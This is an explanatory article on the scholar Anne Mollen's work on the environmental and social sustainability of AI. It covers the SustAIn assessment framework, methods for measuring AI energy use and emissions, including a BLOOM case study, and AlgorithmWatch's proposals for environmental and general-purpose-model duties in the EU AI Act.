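# Anne Mollen on the environmental sustainability of AI, and AlgorithmWatch's advocacy on the EU AI Act

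## Who is Anne Mollen, and what does she mean by sustainable AI?

Anne Mollen is a German communication scholar at the University of Münster who studies the harm artificial intelligence (AI) does to the environment and to the people who build it, use it or live near its data centres. She led SustAIn, a publicly funded project on how to assess the sustainability of AI systems. AlgorithmWatch began the project in November 2020 with the Institute for Ecological Economy Research and the DAI Lab at the Technical University of Berlin. AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that investigates how automated systems affect people and society. It publishes research and journalism, and it campaigns for laws to govern such systems. Much of its writing on sustainable AI appeared without Mollen's name. Those texts represent the organisation's position, and she may not share it in every detail.

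### From online comments to AI

According to *Dr. Anne Mollen*, her University of Münster staff profile, Mollen studied communication and political science in Münster from 2006 to 2009 and then took a master's course in international communications at the University of Leeds. She joined a research centre on the transformation of the state at the University of Bremen, where her project examined how far public debate in the European Union crossed national borders. She received her doctorate in 2018 for a thesis on how people and technology together make up digital spaces for communication. It became a book about online commenting that covered both commenters' habits and the interfaces they used. Seven years later, she argued that studying the interface is a poor way to find the effects of AI.

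From 2021 to 2022, Mollen was Senior Policy and Advocacy Manager at AlgorithmWatch, where she wrote studies and policy recommendations on sustainability and on automation in workplaces and the public sector. She has also advised the Green group in the German parliament and contributed to a G7 conference. By 2023 she was a postdoctoral researcher in Münster and advised AlgorithmWatch as a Senior Research Associate, according to *Anne Mollen*, the European Commission's speaker biography for a social policy forum.

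It is unclear whether she still has a role at AlgorithmWatch. The University of Münster still describes her as an adviser to the organisation and as the leader of SustAIn, but that project has ended. Two biographical notes from 2026 don't mention AlgorithmWatch. One accompanies her essay *Das Unbehagen mit der digitalen Souveränität* (2026) ("Unease about digital sovereignty"), and the other accompanies *AI Infrastructures and Sustainability*, a book she co-edited. At the University of Münster, she is currently affiliated with a centre for sustainability research and with the chair in media sociology held by Sigrid Kannengießer, her frequent co-author.

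### What "sustainable AI" covers

The phrase "sustainable AI" has two meanings, which the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguished in 2021. AI for sustainability means using AI to pursue environmental goals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe cite predicting the environmental impact of an action and reducing the resources used in production as examples. The sustainability of AI concerns the effects of building and running AI.

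An AI program that cuts a factory's electricity bill still needs chips, power and cooling water, and cheaper production may lead the factory to produce more, which economists call a rebound effect. *Between Promises and Hidden Complexities* argues more generally that benefits in a field such as grid management do not by themselves make an AI system sustainable. AlgorithmWatch made the same argument in the German parliament in March 2024. In *Nachhaltige KI*, a handout for the advisory council on sustainable development, Vieth-Ditlmann (2024) objected that people who hope to use AI as a climate tool overlook the large emissions from using it.

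Mollen works on the sustainability of AI, which covers a system's whole life cycle, from raw materials and hardware through training and use to disposal. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. Inference is the computation each time someone uses the finished model, so its total grows with every request, and a figure for training alone can miss much of what a popular model consumes. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Some drafts from 2023 called these foundation models.

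Mollen counts social and economic effects alongside carbon. Her reasons are clearest in *Struggling with generative AI* (Mollen, 2025), an article on the conflicts that followed the launch of ChatGPT. She traces the chain of production and finds harm to people at most stages, almost none of which a carbon figure would measure. Communities in drought-stricken regions fight the construction of data centres that would draw on their water. Workers, many of them in the Global South, sort training data and review disturbing outputs for low pay and with little psychological support. Others live with the mining that supplies the hardware and the pollution from its disposal.

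In the economic part of her argument, Mollen explains why these practices persist. A few companies dominate generative AI because newcomers would need enormous computing power, huge datasets and scarce expertise. She argues that these companies have set extractive norms for how everyone produces large models. In her view, market concentration is therefore a harm in itself and also keeps the environmental and social harms in place.

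In her 2026 essay, Mollen also criticises the European habit of promising "human-centred" AI. She objects that the humans in question are usually Europeans, and that the phrase leaves out the people elsewhere who mine rare earths for the hardware or dispose of the electronic waste. Other scholars have similarly widened the term "sustainable AI". Waelen and van Wynsberghe's *Considering the social and economic sustainability of AI* (2025) is entirely about the non-ecological aspects of sustainability.

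### Information and choice

The idea of digital self-determination connects Mollen's policy work with her later scholarship. Mollen (2022) wrote *Nachhaltige KI und digitale Selbstbestimmung* for CO:DINA, a German research programme on digitalisation and sustainability. The paper addresses what people need to deal with AI in everyday life in a way that is both self-determined and sustainable.

Someone who wants to use the less wasteful of two chatbots cannot identify it if neither company publishes what its product consumes. In a signed editorial for AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn Magazine* (2023), Mollen argued that nobody can know how much damage AI technologies do to the environment without comprehensive measurements. She wanted better data both to inform consumers and to help put pressure on policymakers. In the same editorial, she called for bans on harmful uses and stronger incentives for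 efficiency.

By 2025 she was placing more weight on another obstacle, the lack of alternatives. Mollen writes that people who want a generative AI product in line with their environmental and social convictions have "nearly no options". She is wary of openly released models too, and cites a group of researchers around Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who argue that some companies use openness to set industry standards and to benefit from the free labour of outside developers. Mollen bases her argument on the structure of the market and does not compare individual products. Her argument is still a good reason to doubt that labels and disclosures alone would change much, because a consumption figure helps a user only when a better product exists.

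Her studies of the workplace apply the same concern to employees, who seldom choose the software that assesses them or assigns their tasks. She surveyed how unions were responding to automation at work for the International Trade Union Confederation. She also co-wrote studies for the Hans Böckler Foundation, a German foundation close to the unions, on how employees can take part throughout the development and introduction of machine-learning systems.

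### AI as infrastructure

In the 2025 article, Mollen describes her field as split between two discussions. The first, which she labels AI safety or alignment, deals with hypothetical risks, including risks to humanity's existence, and with making AI systems follow human intentions. The second, AI ethics, deals with existing harms such as discrimination, privacy violations and ecological damage. Nearly all her examples belong to AI ethics.

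She then distinguishes two ways of studying technology and freedom. A researcher can treat a technology as an instrument and ask, for instance, whether social media helps protesters organise or helps a government watch them. Or the researcher can treat the technology as the object of the struggle and ask who decides how companies design, produce and run it. Mollen takes the second approach to generative AI. This fits her preference for the sustainability of AI over AI for sustainability, since in both cases she examines the conditions under which the technology is made and used rather than what it might achieve.

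The article covers market concentration, environmental and social justice, and disputes over training data and accountability. Newspapers, artists and record labels have sued AI companies for using their work without permission. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints with eleven European data protection authorities to stop Meta from training AI on its users' communications. People whom AI systems have falsely linked to misconduct have turned to defamation law, which Mollen thinks is poorly suited to protecting them.

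Engineers can address some of these problems by documenting datasets, curating smaller ones or making a model "unlearn" personal data. Mollen grants that such methods help, but she thinks they leave much of the conflict unaddressed. When a company takes copyrighted text because it expects to get away with it, the problem is the company's conduct and market power, which better documentation doesn't change.

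This is why she turns to infrastructure, by which she means data centres, undersea cables and end devices, as well as models, datasets and the work of adapting a model to particular uses. Most of what matters for sustainability is decided there. A system's ecological impact depends on the size of the model, the hardware, the data centre's electricity mix, and an organisation's decisions about when and where to train, none of which a chatbot user controls.

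Writers on digital policy usually attach "sovereignty" to states and "autonomy" to individuals, although they often mix the two up. Mollen prefers "self-determination" because she wants to study many kinds of actor at once, over time and in particular places. These could include an Indigenous community negotiating with a technology company over a data centre, households unsure of their power supply after one has opened, or data workers in a Kenyan office bargaining over their conditions. The article proposes such research, drawing on existing literature and news reports. It contains no fieldwork or measurements of its own, so it is better evidence of where to look for these conflicts than of how common they are.

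Her next publications extend the proposal. In *The Material Condition*, Mollen and Kannengießer (2026) ask scholars of human–AI communication to look beyond the exchange between a person and a machine. They count people and their habitual practices as part of the infrastructure, including developers, users and those whose data went into a model. They argue that if ethical problems arise from such practices, the problems are not inevitable, and other ways of making AI are at least conceivable. In *Introduction: De-Centring Artificial Intelligence and Rethinking Sustainability*, Mollen, Jansen and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for media research as a whole, calling for studies that follow AI from the mining of minerals to the finished commodity. The book they introduce has chapters on minerals in Amazonia, the Brazilian city of Fortaleza as a hub for digital infrastructure, and energy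 grids in Sweden.

The 2026 essay on sovereignty is the most political of these texts. Mollen begins with Iran, where the government cut off almost all internet traffic on 8 January 2026. She writes that it could do this because it had centralised control of the network. She says European plans for digital sovereignty, which aim to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, are not comparable to this repression, but she worries that they also concentrate decisions in the state. For example, some German interior ministers want to replace the American company Palantir's police software with a European product. Mollen answers that if the software violates fundamental rights, a German copy would violate them too.

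Mollen wants to keep the word "sovereignty" because a democratic state must be able to act against powerful companies, and because using the word at least raises the question of who the sovereign is. But she takes from Hannah Arendt the warning that even a sovereign popular will, of the kind Rousseau imagined, tends to suppress differences that politics should leave open. She therefore pairs sovereignty with self-determination, by which she means a decentralised process in which many individuals and groups shape technology.

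Mollen uses climate policy as her test case, arguing that large technology companies present sustainability as an efficiency problem that data analysis and AI can solve. She cites a Google policy paper on AI and Europe's climate goals as an example. Governments find this offer attractive because they can avoid asking citizens for painful changes, but accepting it gives more influence to the companies they say they want to depend on less. Mollen prefers the approach of Bits & Bäume ("Bits and Trees"), a civil-society network that favours public infrastructure, openness and technology deliberately designed not to scale. In March 2026 she applied these ideas to practical politics in *Für eine selbstbestimmte und gemeinwohlorientierte Digitalisierung in NRW in den planetaren Grenzen* (Mollen, Glawatzki and Kannengießer, 2026), which addressed a set of demands to the state government of North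 Rhine-Westphalia.

### Is the word too broad?

In *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, Schütze (2024) argues that "sustainable AI" is an umbrella term that props up the status quo. In his view, economic interests and faith in technical fixes drive enthusiasm for the term, which co-opts real climate solutions and creates an illusion of progress while exploitation continues. Using the term to cover carbon, wages, discrimination and market power could make this worse, since a company might advertise one efficient chip or one decent labour contract and call its AI sustainable even as its total consumption rises.

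Mollen shares much of the diagnosis, as her criticism of the efficiency story shows, but she keeps the term "sustainable AI" and disputes who gets to define it. Her work suggests that a narrow definition would suit the companies better. They can readily report carbon saved per unit of output, but a definition that includes water, working conditions and market power is much harder to satisfy through publicity alone.

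That is a convincing reply to the charge of greenwashing, but it is less useful for comparing a system that uses less electricity with one that treats its data workers better. Electricity use and the treatment of workers have no common unit, and the infrastructure writings offer no rule for weighing them. SustAIn dealt with this problem by keeping the items separate. A checklist in the March 2023 issue of AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn magazine* (2023) has separate entries for fairness, human supervision and data protection, so a failure on one stays visible next to a success on another.

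## How did the SustAIn project assess AI systems and measure their environmental cost?

The SustAIn researchers drew up a catalogue of criteria for AI systems and turned part of it into a questionnaire that organisations can answer about their own systems. Mollen and a colleague at AlgorithmWatch also proposed a way for companies to measure energy use and emissions. The German environment ministry funded the project for about three years through a programme of AI "lighthouse projects" for the environment and climate. AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn* website gives the project's end date as October 2023, but the project page on the organisation's main site gives January 2024.

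### How the researchers chose the criteria

*Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner et al., 2023) explains how the team arrived at its criteria. Mollen co-wrote the paper with Friederike Rohde of the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) and five others. The team reviewed 112 academic publications on the social, ecological and economic effects of AI and eight existing impact assessments, including one by the Canadian government. They grouped the problems they found into criteria, wrote a profile of each, and then looked for checkable indicators. The literature offered few indicators for economic effects, so the team devised its own.

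Next, the researchers separated what an organisation can change, in general or in a particular AI system, from what only policy can change. They turned the indicators within an organisation's control into a questionnaire. Four organisations that develop AI tested it, with one interview before and one after, and experts from industry, policy and academia discussed the indicators at workshops in May 2021 and February 2022. The researchers had agreed not to publish the test data, so their paper illustrates the questionnaire with invented answers, and outsiders cannot judge how well it worked in the four organisations.

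The SustAIn project developed the SCAIS Framework (Sustainability Criteria and Indicators for Artificial Intelligence Systems). It has 19 criteria and 67 indicators in four dimensions: organisational governance (six criteria), social (six), ecological (four) and economic (three). The governance criteria include a code of conduct and a way for people to report errors or unfair decisions. For fairness, one of the social criteria, assessors check whether the developers have defined vulnerable groups and measured bias. The economic criteria cover open access to code and data, and fair wages for everyone who works on the system.

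The researchers also assign nearly every criterion to one or more of six life-cycle phases: organisational embedding, conceptualisation, data management, model development, implementation, and use. These phases describe an organisation's work on a system and do not include mining or disposal, although the fourth ecological criterion covers hardware.

| Ecological criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|
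| Energy consumption | Attention to energy use during development; preference for simpler models; reuse of pre-trained models; measurement of efficiency; compression of models; efficient training methods; reduction of data |
| CO2 and greenhouse gas emissions | Carbon footprint; carbon efficiency; compensation of emissions |
| Sustainability potential in application | A sustainable goal for the system; sustainability criteria in its decisions; promotion of sustainable products; promotion of sustainable consumption; lower resource use in processes or products; effect on product quality and service life |
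| Resource consumption of hardware infrastructure | Certified hardware; certified data centres; data-centre efficiency in energy, water and carbon; recycling rate; reuse rate; plans for waste disposal |

Most of the energy indicators concern good practice rather than the amount of energy used, so a company could compress its model, train it efficiently and still use an enormous amount of electricity. Water appears only as an example of a data-centre efficiency metric. The framework is also dated, because the team reviewed papers from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and concentrated on supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

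The first SustAIn magazine lists only 13 criteria. AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022), by Mollen and three co-authors, covers the social, environmental and economic dimensions but omits the six governance criteria, which apply to all three.

### A questionnaire instead of an index

An organisation answers 48 to 66 questions in the online tool, depending on what its AI system does. A company that uses AI only in an industrial process can skip the questions about fairness to individuals. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023), the tool marks the answers in traffic-light colours and recommends improvements. It is available only in German.

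The third magazine, AlgorithmWatch's *A Different Take on AI* (2023), reproduces a sample result. Eleven of 19 topics are rated as good, five as passable and three as needing improvement, including direct resource consumption. The team decided not to calculate an overall score, which could have hidden the poor result on energy.

But the decision also meant that the project did not rank AI systems, although it was called "The Sustainability Index for Artificial Intelligence". The results AlgorithmWatch listed at the end of the project include the magazines, the tool and a set of guidelines, but no comparative index. Nobody could compile an index from the tool's results either, because the tool doesn't store them or show them to anyone but the user.

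No one checks the answers either. An organisation can still use the result to find its own weak points, but a customer or regulator could not rely on it. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose an audit by outsiders once a system is in use. The auditors interview the people behind an AI project, rate what they find against a catalogue of criteria and produce an overview for public debate. The audit does not lead to a label either, and because auditors rely on interviews, they depend to some extent on what the organisation tells them.

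Neither method fully resolves conflicts between criteria. Rohde and colleagues give the example of a company that moves its computing from its own servers to a large cloud provider. The move will often save energy, but it also strengthens the few firms that dominate the cloud market. The SustAIn researchers leave such choices to public negotiation. Züger and colleagues rank the environment first, society second and the economy third. This ranking would favour the move to the cloud, but it doesn't determine how large the energy saving must be to justify the extra market power.

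### The three magazines

The first magazine, from summer 2022, argued that the debate about sustainable AI needed better evidence and practical examples. In her editorial, Mollen (2022) complained about the misuse of a well-known figure from a study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, which equated the emissions from developing a large language model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. Rohde later explained the mistake in an interview with Jungblut (2024), in *How Can Energy Guzzling AI Become More Sustainable?* People had quoted the figure as the emissions from training, but it was for a search for the best design of a neural network. Many companies never do this search because they start from a model someone else has trained. The magazine's practical examples included the Green Consumption Assistant, which AlgorithmWatch presented as a use of machine learning in online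 retail to promote sustainable consumption.

The second magazine, AlgorithmWatch's *AI's Environmental Report Card* (spring 2023), argued that anyone who presents AI as a climate solution should prove that it works, counting the whole life cycle. One example was the self-driving minibus, which some German politicians hope will bring public transport back to the countryside. The sensors, computers and other extra hardware account for only about 5% of a minibus's power consumption, but producing them causes more than a quarter of its CO2 emissions. The researchers found 16 rural pilot projects, only one of which studied whether the buses could reduce reliance on private cars. They concluded that trains and large buses are almost always better for the climate.

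Another case in the same issue compares AI's electricity use with its benefits. Andreas Meyer of the DAI Lab simulated the energy supply of a Berlin housing complex with 224 flats from October to December. Adding energy storage raised the share of renewable electricity from 45% to 58% without any AI. The most complex AI forecasting model then raised it to 62%, using 5.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for its development, training and use. A much simpler machine-learning model reached 61% with 0.4 kWh. AI was worth the electricity it used in this complex, but storage raised the renewable share more, and the most complex model added only one percentage point over the simpler one. The simulation covered one complex in the darker months, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

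The third issue, published in autumn 2023, made the more political argument that society should decide where to use AI at all. Its main example was personalised advertising, in which AI systems build profiles of users and predict which advertisements will work on them. The researchers had a laptop repeatedly open about 200 of the most visited German websites, with and without an ad blocker. Blocking the advertisements cut the processor's energy use by 10%. The researchers could not take similar measurements for the servers that profile users and auction advertising space, because advertising companies hold that information and are not always willing to share it.

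### "Just Measure It"

AlgorithmWatch's policy brief *Just Measure It* (2023), published in the third magazine, addresses this lack of company data. Mollen wrote it with Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, then AlgorithmWatch's deputy team lead for policy and advocacy, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They wanted the law to require public reports.

Measurement begins with training, where it is easiest. Developers should record the type and number of chips they used, the number of calculations, the computing time and the energy consumed. Because most of this computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), they should also record GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. They should record power consumption separately for the infrastructure without any computing, the machines on standby, and the machines while computing.

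The log also includes the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kWh used by the computing equipment requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling and other overheads. PUE doesn't measure whether the equipment is doing useful work, so a data centre full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE. This is one reason to record standby power separately.

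*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, contains the formula that connects these entries:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE

The carbon footprint is the data centre's total electricity use for the task multiplied by the emissions per kWh of the local electricity supply. If the computing equipment uses 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) to train a model in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the total is 1,200 MWh. Training then causes 360 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 300 grams of CO2 per kWh, compared with 60 tonnes on a grid that emits 50 grams.

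Both cases use the same amount of electricity, so companies need to report energy and emissions separately. A company that published only the 60 tonnes would appear to have an efficient model, when its emissions were low only because its grid was clean. Electricity use matters even when the power is clean because, as Rohde told Jungblut, renewable power is scarce in Germany, and AI competes for it with transport and other sectors that are switching to electricity.

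Developers depend on others for some of the necessary information. Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann want hardware manufacturers such as Nvidia to publish environmental data on widely used products. Without such data, a developer that knows how many chips it uses still cannot work out the environmental impact of making them. Some manufacturers already reported emissions in 2023, but only for a handful of products.

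Consumption during inference is harder to estimate, because nobody knows before launch how often people will use a product. The brief proposes that the provider define scenarios of low, middle and high use, and estimate the consumption in each through test runs or, preferably, simulations. After the launch, the provider calculates the actual average consumption over a certain period and corrects the scenarios if they were far off. This would make it harder for providers to publish a flattering forecast and never revise it. But providers would define their own scenarios, so one company's "middle use" could be another's "high use", and comparing products would require common definitions.

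### Checking the BLOOM example

The brief uses BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters (the values a model learns during training), to show why training figures are not enough. The brief puts emissions from energy use in training at around 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that includes other greenhouse gases. Including hardware production and operational energy doubles that amount.

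These numbers match the original study, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), which calculated 24.7 tonnes for dynamic power consumption alone and 50.5 tonnes for all processes from equipment manufacturing to operation. The brief's wording is slightly loose, however. Dynamic power is only what the machines draw for the computing itself, so the smaller figure leaves out some of the energy used in training. The "operational energy" in the larger figure does not include the public's later use of the model, which the brief rightly treats as an additional environmental impact.

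A company that logged only its final training run would also leave out most of its computing emissions. *BLOOM* (2022), the developers' own paper, attributes only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing to the final run, and the rest to intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work.

The same paper gives a rare early figure for emissions from inference. Running BLOOM on 16 GPUs in a commercial data centre emitted about 20 kilograms a day. At that rate, it would take more than three years of use to match the 24.7 tonnes from training. But this was one small installation, and a popular chatbot needs far more hardware.

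BLOOM also illustrates the calculation well. It was trained on the French grid, which emitted only 57 grams per kWh, and the *LLaMA* researchers calculated its emissions as 27 tonnes. At the American average of 385 grams, which they used to compare models, the same electricity would have caused about 180 tonnes.

Outsiders' estimates of a model's training footprint can be far off when they don't know where it was trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated the footprints of many models from incomplete information. It put BLOOM at 220 tonnes, against published figures of 50 to 80, and attributed the gap to its assumptions about location and electricity mix. Most of its other estimates came close to the reference figures, so estimates from incomplete information can still be useful. However, its example of a close match is GPT-4, whose reference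 figure was itself an estimate, so both figures could be wrong.

### Does measuring burden small firms?

Critics of mandatory measurement say it is too complicated, burdens small and medium-sized companies in particular, and so hinders innovation. Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann reply that easy-to-use methods already exist for measuring energy, emissions, water, minerals and electronic waste, and that companies can log much of the data automatically.

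The brief's conclusion that there is no lack of technical means for measurement is convincing for energy use in training. CodeCarbon, for example, is a free program that runs alongside a developer's own code and estimates its emissions. But a small firm that rents computing power needs its supplier to provide the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and electricity mix, and it can't measure the minerals in a chip. The brief also acknowledges that methods for inference "have not yet been established", which weakens its conclusion.

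AlgorithmWatch had also printed a version of the objection a few months earlier. In the second magazine, Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, said that smaller companies are less likely to have the infrastructure to analyse their emissions, and that "we can't expect them to be responsible for monitoring them". She also wanted more transparency and asked policymakers to specify what developers should report. The two positions are compatible if cloud providers, chip manufacturers and the developers of large models do most of the measuring and pass the figures on. The brief partly takes this approach by naming the provider or data centre as the source of its training data.

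### What companies disclosed in 2025

In 2023, Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann thought that recording energy consumption during inference would probably not be feasible under the planned law. Two years later, some of the largest companies voluntarily published figures for inference. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how he got the figure. The French company Mistral released a more detailed environmental report that summer.

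Google followed in August with *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). It reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, counting idle machines and overheads such as cooling as well as active chips. It also said that emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold within a year. The emissions figure uses "market-based" accounting for electricity, which credits a company for the clean power it buys, so it reflects Google's energy contracts as well as its efficiency.

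One critic, Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objects to Google's choice of the median, the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use. If nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 20, the median is 0.2 but the average is almost 2.2. Google defended the median as more representative of a typical user. Joshi complains that the company did not say in which direction its data were skewed, but he quotes a passage stating that small groups of prompts "consume a disproportionate amount of energy". The average is therefore probably higher than the median, and *Just Measure It* asked for the average.

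Joshi also points out that the Google figure covers only text. Images and videos generally need more energy, and Google was promoting its video generator at the time. His most important objection is that Google published no total for its AI services. Even with a 44-fold improvement per prompt, emissions can rise if people send many more prompts, or if the company adds AI answers to searches whose users never asked for them. He notes that growth in Google's overall energy consumption doubled between 2023 and 2024 and attributes this to generative AI. That is plausible but unproven, because the company's total also includes all its other services.

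The figures are also hard to compare with earlier estimates. In the third magazine, the engineer Shaolei Ren said that ChatGPT needed about 500 millilitres of water for 20 to 50 questions and answers. That is 10 to 25 millilitres each, roughly 40 to 100 times Google's figure. The two estimates cover different products in different years and use different methods, so it is unclear from them how much of the gap is real progress. The disclosures of 2025 show that a company with its own data centres can measure what inference consumes. To calculate total consumption, outsiders would also need the average consumption per request and the number of requests, for images and video as well as text.

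## What did AlgorithmWatch ask the EU AI Act to require?

AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to require companies to disclose the environmental impact of every AI system and to give the original developers of general-purpose models legal duties of their own. The European Commission's first draft of the law, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), included neither requirement.

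The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. A system is high-risk, and subject to extra duties, if the law lists its use as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. For environmental impact, the Commission relied entirely on voluntary codes of conduct, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*. A company could write its own commitments or make none. The Commission had sounded more ambitious in its 2020 white paper on AI, where it wrote that the environmental impact of AI systems "needs to be duly considered" throughout their life cycle and supply chain. AlgorithmWatch later quoted this passage back to the Commission.

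The draft then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents member states' governments. Each adopted its own version, and in 2023 they negotiated a final text with the Commission in talks called the trilogue.

### Disclosure for every AI system

AlgorithmWatch published *Ensure minimum transparency on the ecological sustainability parameters for all AI systems* (2023) in April, two months before Parliament voted. It drafted the document with support from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and Mollen's name is not on it. The document is mostly proposed legal text.

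The most far-reaching proposal was a new paragraph in Article 52, which dealt with transparency. It would require providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market, to document the resources consumed by design, data management, training and the underlying infrastructure, along with their methods for reducing that consumption. This would apply to all AI systems regardless of risk level, including music recommenders as well as hiring tools. AlgorithmWatch later explained in *Sustainable AI* that it wanted the rule to be this broad because all AI systems affect the environment, so all providers should disclose the damage their systems might cause.

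AlgorithmWatch called for "public-facing" transparency, but under the Article 52 paragraph it proposed, providers would make the information available only "upon request". The paragraph doesn't specify who may ask or how quickly the provider must answer, and anyone comparing chatbots would have to send a separate request for each one. AlgorithmWatch also wrote in the paragraph that providers "should" document their impact, but used the stronger "shall" in an accompanying recital. EU lawmakers normally use "shall" in articles, which are binding, and "should" in recitals, which only explain them.

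The paragraph doesn't mention inference either. Its list is open-ended, so a regulator could have interpreted it to include inference, but a provider could have argued that training figures were enough. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a survey of eleven jurisdictions, found that environmental rules for AI tend to concentrate on training rather than inference.

AlgorithmWatch's proposals for Annex VIII would have made some of the information public. This annex listed what companies and authorities had to enter in an EU database. Providers of high-risk AI systems, and of a few other kinds, would have had to add an assessment of environmental impact. Public authorities would have had to add the foreseeable impact of the AI systems they used, including energy consumption during use. A private company's music recommender would still not have been in the database.

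AlgorithmWatch asked for two further changes concerning high-risk systems. Deployers, which use AI systems in their own work and which early drafts called "users", would have to assess the foreseeable environmental impact of a high-risk system before putting it into use. AlgorithmWatch also proposed changing Article 7 so that the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list on the grounds of environmental harm. The Commission would consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it could easily be reversed.

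### What Parliament adopted

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It added a paragraph to Article 12 that required high-risk systems to have logging functions that can record energy consumption and be used to measure or calculate resource use and environmental impact in every phase of the life cycle. Article 28b contained a similar rule for foundation models and required providers to design them to use less energy and produce less waste.

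| Subject | AlgorithmWatch, April 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the rules on consumption | Any AI system | High-risk systems and foundation models |
| Main duty | Document consumption and disclose it upon request | Build in the ability to measure and log consumption |
| Reducing consumption | Document the methods | Design foundation models to use less |
| Environmental harm as a ground for high-risk status | Yes | Yes |
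| Environmental assessment by deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |

Parliament also wrote a general principle into Article 4a that companies should develop and use all AI systems in a sustainable and environmentally friendly way. This was the only one of its environmental provisions that was as broad as AlgorithmWatch wanted, but it set no binding requirements.

Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann set out their measurement method that autumn in AlgorithmWatch's brief *Just Measure It*. They credited Parliament with "important steps in the right direction", but these steps fell short of the public reports they wanted. In her November editorial, Mollen wrote that the member states' governments had shown little interest in mandatory measurement and that leaving it out "would be negligent".

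The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research organisation, was in favour too, but it found more wrong with the text. In its press release *Ecological alignment of Artificial Intelligence*, the lawyer Peter Gailhofer called Parliament's draft "an important and correct step". Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) agreed in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, a policy brief from a project for the German Environment Agency, that the measurement rules were feasible. Researchers already had a life-cycle method for calculating the energy, emissions, materials and water behind digital services such as video streaming, and it would work for AI.

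Gailhofer and colleagues mainly objected that most of the new rules applied to the wrong systems. Parliament had barely changed the high-risk list, so companies would have to study environmental risks mainly in systems that were listed for other reasons. The maker of a hiring tool would have to log the tool's electricity use, while AI that controls a hazardous industrial plant might escape the rules. They exempted foundation models from this criticism because the definition of those models captures systems that need a lot of energy. They wanted to add industrial installations and waterworks to the high-risk list.

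They also focused more than AlgorithmWatch's April paper did on what AI systems cause people and machines to do. A farming system trained on poor data may recommend too much nitrogen fertiliser. A self-driving car may circle the block instead of parking while its owner shops. Measuring the computer's electricity use would reveal neither problem, and AlgorithmWatch's disclosure rule, though broad, would probably have missed them too.

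Gailhofer and colleagues doubted that the authorities could enforce the rules, because environmental damage accumulates slowly and often has no identifiable victim to complain, and because regulators are short of staff and information. They therefore wanted associations to have the right to bring legal proceedings and researchers to have access to company data. They also suggested thresholds for mandatory disclosure, such as computing equipment that continuously draws 10 kilowatts or a service with €100,000 in annual turnover. Such a threshold would have exempted hobbyists and very small firms, whereas AlgorithmWatch's paragraph on "any AI system" covered them.

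### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model?

Suppose a company trains a language model on text from the internet. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. If the tool ranks women lower because of patterns in the training text, the employer sees only the ranking. The software firm may notice the problem, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. A law that regulates only the finished hiring tool makes these two firms responsible for preventing bias that they can't fully control. They also can't report how much electricity the training took, because neither of them knows.

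AlgorithmWatch demanded that the Act place duties on the developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In a spring 2023 statement, it endorsed five recommendations by a group of AI experts that included Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. The group argued that nobody can effectively reduce the risks of a GPAI model at the level of the application alone. It said developers should be responsible for the data they use and the design choices they make, and should not be able to escape that responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The group wanted a definition of GPAI broad enough to include image and speech recognition as well as chatbots. It also warned lawmakers against prescribing narrow tests, which companies could treat as a formality. AlgorithmWatch added that businesses and authorities remain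 responsible for how they use models built by others.

The disclaimer mattered because the Council's version of the law let a GPAI provider avoid duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. In the example, the developer could forbid using its model in hiring and leave the software firm legally responsible.

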